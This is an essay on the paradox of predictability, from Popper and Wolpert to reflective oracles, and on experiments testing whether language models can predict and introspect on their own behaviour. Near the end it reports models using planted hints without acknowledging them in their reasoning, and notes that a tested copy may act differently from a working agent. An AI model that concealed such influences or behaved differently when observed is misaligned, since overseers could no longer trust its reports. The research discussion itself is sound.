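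Takács sides with Gijsbers but overstates the result, concluding that "no deterministic system C can ever be predicted". In the passage Takács quotes, Gijsbers says only that a predictor "will not, in general" be able to predict such a system. The stronger claim is false because eclipses can be predicted.

Takács makes a better point in objecting that Rummens and Cuypers consider only the case where the predictor and its target are separate. If predictor and target count as one system, as Popper held, the predictor and the contrary box form a single deterministic machine that cannot correctly record at 11:59 what its own state will be at noon, and the two-lamp argument is a special case of Popper's claim.

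Even so, merging the two does not make every self-prediction fail, as two questions from Ismael show. A machine asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no" will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no". If the question is instead whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", either answer will be right. The machine is predicting itself in both cases, and only the function $f$ differs.

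### What the paradox says about determinism

Syrakos argues that the paradox has no implications for determinism. Without the word "predict", the domino task is an instruction to prop the domino up and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stand. The laws rule out both. The computer fails because determinism leaves it no freedom, whereas some defenders of free will had hoped the case would show the opposite. Syrakos adds that a device is counterpredictive only relative to a convention. If someone swaps the colours on its two buttons, the same device with the same wiring does what was predicted.

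This refutes any argument from the paradox against metaphysical determinism, but it is less effective against Popper's target, scientific determinism. On that view, a predictor can produce a record, in a code agreed beforehand, that matches the later event. If the laws make a matching record impossible, the predictor has failed, even though the laws explain why. Swapping the colours also works only on a simple circuit. A contrary person who knows the new code will defy predictions made in it too, and so could a machine sophisticated enough to interpret it.

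Syrakos also argues that complete self-prediction is impossible even without a contrary device. Suppose a computer predicts its own state at twice the speed of real time. Its state after 10 seconds then describes its state at 20 seconds, which describes its state at 40, and so on forever. Syrakos concludes that a finite memory would have to hold an infinite amount of information, unless the computer is idle. This does not quite follow, because a finite computer that receives no outside input eventually repeats its states, so a finite description can cover its whole future. Syrakos denies that the paradox shows anything about determinism, but he accepts that complete self-prediction is impossible, which is the premise Popper used against the scientific version of determinism.

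Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, show that the paradox does not need determinism. The same contradiction arises if a being that calculates nothing, and simply receives information from the future, tells a contrary device what the device will do. In their everyday version, someone correctly predicts that you will have eggs for breakfast, and you skip the eggs because you heard the prediction. This is impossible, because if you skip the eggs, the prediction was not correct. They conclude that the paradox can be resolved without denying that an all-predicting being could exist inside the world. That is correct if the being may keep its predictions to itself, since the contradiction arises only when it has to reveal a correct prediction to a working contrary device.

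Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the combination is logically impossible, but wants to know why. He points out that mathematicians often look for a second proof of a theorem because the first shows that it is true without explaining why. He asks what stops a predictor who will meet a contrary device in the future from knowing the laws and the starting conditions now and working out the consequences. Dorst takes the puzzle as support for Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the world, including its future.

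Ismael (2019) answers that deterministic laws fix the future only given the total state of the world, which nobody inside the world can know. A list of past events, however long, cannot rule out interference from something not on the list. To deduce tomorrow's events from it, one needs the further premise that the list is complete, which no amount of observation can establish. Special relativity makes the difficulty worse, because what happens here in an hour may depend on a flash of light that is already on its way, and no signal could carry information about it here before it arrives.

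This explains why metaphysical determinism does not imply that a predictor could exist inside the world. It does not explain the case of the two lamps, because the prediction would still fail if the room were shielded from outside influences. Ismael therefore adds that the prediction interferes with the event it is about.

In a later exchange, *Author Response to Commentaries* (Ismael 2024) takes this interference to show that the future really is open for us, which comes close to Popper's old step from failed self-prediction to indeterminism. Ismael distinguishes interference from ignorance, on the grounds that an obstacle blocking your view hides a fact that does not depend on what you think, whereas there is no such independent fact to find when your prediction helps to produce the event. Zhu, one of the commentators, objected that this wrongly infers unstable facts from unstable appearances.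 The objection looks right for the two lamps, at least, because the default press of the red button and the lighting of the blue lamp both follow from the starting state, and the predictor can know both in advance.

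## How far can an AI agent predict itself?

David Wolpert, then a researcher at NASA, proved a strict limit on self-prediction that applies to an AI agent as much as to Popper's calculating machine. He states it in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part II* as "No physical computer is predictable to itself." The theorem rules out less than this suggests, and it leaves open most of what anyone would want an agent to predict about itself.

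### Wolpert's theorems

Wolpert defines his terms broadly. A *question* is any function that takes a complete history of the universe and returns one answer from a fixed set, so "Will it be cloudy in Greenwich at noon?" counts. A *physical computer* is anything with an input and an output, where the output consists of a question and an answer to it. A system is *predictable* to a computer if, for every yes-or-no question about the system's answer, some input guarantees that the computer answers correctly. A correct answer counts even if the computer has mistaken the question and is right by accident.

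Suppose that a computer were predictable to itself. One yes-or-no question about its answer is "Is your answer no?", so some input would have to guarantee a correct reply. But, as Ismael's example of the same question showed, yes and no would both be wrong. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reduces the proof to one line. Let $Y$ be the computer's answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. A correct answer requires

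$$Y = -Y,$$

and neither value satisfies this. A computer cannot output the opposite of its own output.

Unlike Popper's proof with the twin machines, Wolpert's does not depend on how long a calculation takes. It holds even for an infinitely fast computer, for one that answers after the event, and for one whose input already contains the correct value. Wolpert calls the earlier work informal and says that Popper's notion of "structurally identical predictors" has no formal meaning. That seems harsh, since it is easy to define two digital machines with the same design and the same starting state. Popper was also trying to prove more than Wolpert's theorem does. The theorem produces one question that the computer must fail to answer correctly, about the answer itself, and does not show that the computer must fail to predict the rest of its memory.

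A companion theorem concerns two computers, named Alice and Bob after Wolpert's illustration. Each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. If Bob is asked whether Alice's answer is yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer is no, then Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong. Since both are part of the universe, they cannot both be infallible about it. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I*, notes that the result still holds if a "computer" includes human beings. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, adds that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his counterpart to a universal computer.

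These theorems rule out a guarantee of being right on every question, but they allow an agent to be right on most. Suppose Alice and Bob are each asked one of two questions, chosen independently and at random: "Is the other's answer yes?" or "Is the other's answer no?" Half the time they get different questions, and then exactly one of them is wrong. If they share the errors equally, each can still be right 75 per cent of the time, which agrees with a bound Wolpert derives. If they get different questions less often, both can do better, and Wolpert shows that their accuracy can come as close to perfect as one likes.

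### Shortcuts, plans and probabilities

An agent can often predict a coarse feature of its behaviour without working out the details. For example, it can tell from the last digits of two 1,000-digit numbers whether their product will be even before it multiplies them. It also knows before sorting a list of 10,000 names that the result will have 10,000 entries.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) studies processes with no shortcut, whose later states nobody can compute faster than by simulating them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems are like this. Even when the full state has no shortcut, one feature of it may still be easy to compute. Constant-factor speedups also don't count as shortcuts in this theory, since for any Turing machine, another can be designed to do the same computation in any chosen fraction of the time,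 apart from the time needed to read the input. An outside observer with faster hardware can therefore simulate an agent well ahead of the agent itself, even if the agent has no shortcut for predicting its own behavior.

A plan is a prediction that the agent helps to make true. If a coding agent writes "next I will run the tests" in its notes, then reads the notes and runs the tests, the prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it remains true after the agent reads it. Reading the note affects the agent by leading it to do what the note predicts. MacKay had claimed that a prediction about someone's future cannot allow for the effect of that person's learning it. Wolpert replies that control theory refutes this, since engineers know how to calculate an action while allowing for its later effects. But a plan's accuracy depends on how much control the agent has over the outcome, so the agent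 may be right that it will run the tests but wrong that they will pass.

A probabilistic prediction can sometimes be right when no definite prediction can. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows this with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. Given a program $M$ and a number $p$, the oracle answers 1 if the probability that $M$ outputs 1 is greater than $p$, and 0 if it is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. $M$ may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output.

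Now let $M$ be a program that does the opposite. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0. Call the probability $q$:

- If $q$ were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1, so $M$ would always output 0 and $q$ would be 0.
- If $q$ were below one half, the oracle would always answer 0, so $M$ would always output 1 and $q$ would be 1.
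- If $q$ is exactly one half, the oracle may toss a fair coin. $M$ then outputs 1 half the time, as required.

The contrary lamp box needed a prediction of one half, which a coin toss can supply but neither of its buttons could. Tossing a coin also settles the conflict between Alice and Bob, which has the same structure as Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither player can be sure of predicting the other, but each can correctly expect heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents using a reflective oracle always end up in such an equilibrium.

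The method works only because $M$ receives the result of the coin toss and not the forecast. If a box always lit the blue lamp after reading "50 per cent", the forecast would still be wrong, because the chance of blue would be 100 per cent.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that reflective oracles are not computable, so no actual agent can run one. Some are "limit computable", which means a program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, although in general no one can tell how close they are. Reflective oracles are still useful for theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses them to design ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their universe. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities,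 including those of its own behaviour. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that an ideal predictor of this kind can also learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. For example, if every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, the predictor learns this even when the odd-numbered bits follow no rule it could learn.

### Two questions for a language model

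Suppose a user asks a language model what the second word of its answer would be if it were asked, "What is the capital of France? Answer in a full sentence." The model can first work out the answer, "The capital of France is Paris", in written notes or in its internal calculations, and then report "capital". The prediction is about a separate conversation, so making it does not change the answer given there. If that conversation takes place later, the model has had time to simulate it.

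Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. At a higher temperature, it might sometimes begin "Paris is", so the most accurate self-prediction would be a probability for each possible second word.

Now the user writes, "Say yes if and only if you will say no", and allows no other reply. If the model says yes, it has not said no, so it should not have said yes. If it says no, it should have said yes. More training, memory or time would not help. (If the user allowed other replies, the model could obey by saying "maybe", since it would then say neither yes nor no.) But an observer can run a copy of the model on the same message at temperature zero, see that it says no, and correctly predict that the original will too.

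### Experiments on self-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider with the same evidence. They asked models about some property of their answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option, then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Neither model could write out any reasoning before answering. Later researchers have repeated and criticised this comparison.

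| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, properties of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, properties of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B, giving way to hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage cannot come from one model being more capable overall. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain if it had merely memorised a description of itself.

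The advantage did not extend to longer outputs, where the models did no better than always guessing the most common result. They could not predict the length of their own response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be favourable. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about, which would be possible for one word but not for a whole review.

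*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better than it predicts the other without any introspection. A fairer test compares a model with one that has nearly the same internal knowledge. When models were tested this way on judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a model's stated judgements tracked its own internal probabilities no better than they tracked another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related explanation, that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. If so, the advantage in the table is real, but a close copy of a model would have the same advantage in predicting that model.

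Privileged access means having information about one's own state that an outside observer lacks. One model seemed to show it by correctly identifying its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this by having four models judge the temperature behind their own and one another's sentences, given the same prompt and text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the models were no more accurate about themselves than outsiders were. They judged by style, generally reporting a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was.

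The cross-training comparison has also given a negative result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how they would behave if someone changed the prompt. Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did when both were trained on the same record of it. Results may differ for larger models.

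Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models, so the task did not require access to internal activity. When the labels were instead unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

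Singh and colleagues also repeated a test by Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had altered their internal activity. The team could not use Claude, so they tested four openly available models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too. They seem to have detected something unusual without being able to tell what caused it.

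Singh and colleagues accept that the 2024 result is consistent with a model simulating its own calculation, but deny that this would be introspection in the strong sense, because the model need not represent its own states as such. That distinction matters much more for whether models are self-aware than for whether they can predict themselves, since a model that gets the right second word by simulation has still predicted it.

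Forecasting an agent's success is a different task from forecasting its behavior, because success also depends on the world. Even if a model could predict its answer exactly, it could not infer from that alone whether the answer is true. Binder and colleagues review earlier studies in which a model estimated, before answering a factual question, whether it would answer correctly. Several found that training improved these estimates even on unfamiliar kinds of question. One of them, by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, also found mixed but generally positive evidence that models of the GPT-3 generation predicted their own success better than outsiders did.

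The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed". The positive results are strongest when specially trained models give short answers, which a model could plausibly work out and inspect.

### Which errors does Popper's argument require?

Most of the errors in these experiments have nothing to do with Popper's argument. Llama 70B mispredicted more than half of its short answers, but giving the correct prediction would not have changed the answer, because the check took place in a separate conversation. Training also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, so many of its original errors were avoidable.

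The temperature errors occur because the software applies the temperature setting after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network has only the resulting text as evidence of the setting. Including the setting in the prompt could correct this.

The failures on long outputs are closer to Popper's regress, because the model had too few steps to compose a whole review internally before answering. But the experimenters imposed that limit by forbidding written reasoning. A model allowed to write the review first could read it and report whether it was favourable, and at temperature zero it should write the same review in the later conversation. The regress prevents a prediction from arriving in time only when the model has to predict the same run that is producing the prediction.

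Only questions like "Is your answer no?" produce errors that no training, access or extra time could remove. Such questions are rare in ordinary use, but they can arise without anyone intending a paradox. Suppose an agent must predict whether its manager will approve its next action, and the manager rejects any action the agent marks as certain to be approved. The agent can't correctly mark any action as certain, even if it understands the manager perfectly.

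An agent's report of what it will do is therefore fallible evidence. If an agent says it will ask before deleting any files, the report may describe a plan it will follow, or it may only be what such agents usually say. The agent may also leave out something that influences it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

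An outside observer can sometimes predict an agent better than the agent predicts itself. GPT-4o did two percentage points better than Llama 70B at predicting when Llama 70B would give way. Often the simplest method is to put a copy of the agent in the situation and watch what it does. Binder and colleagues recommend this over asking for a prediction in cases like theirs. The copy needs the same instructions, information and settings as the original, and at a temperature above zero the observer needs many runs to estimate how often each action occurs. A copy that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently from an agent doing real work. If the observer then tells the agent what the copy did, that forecast becomes part of the agent's input and may change what the agent does.
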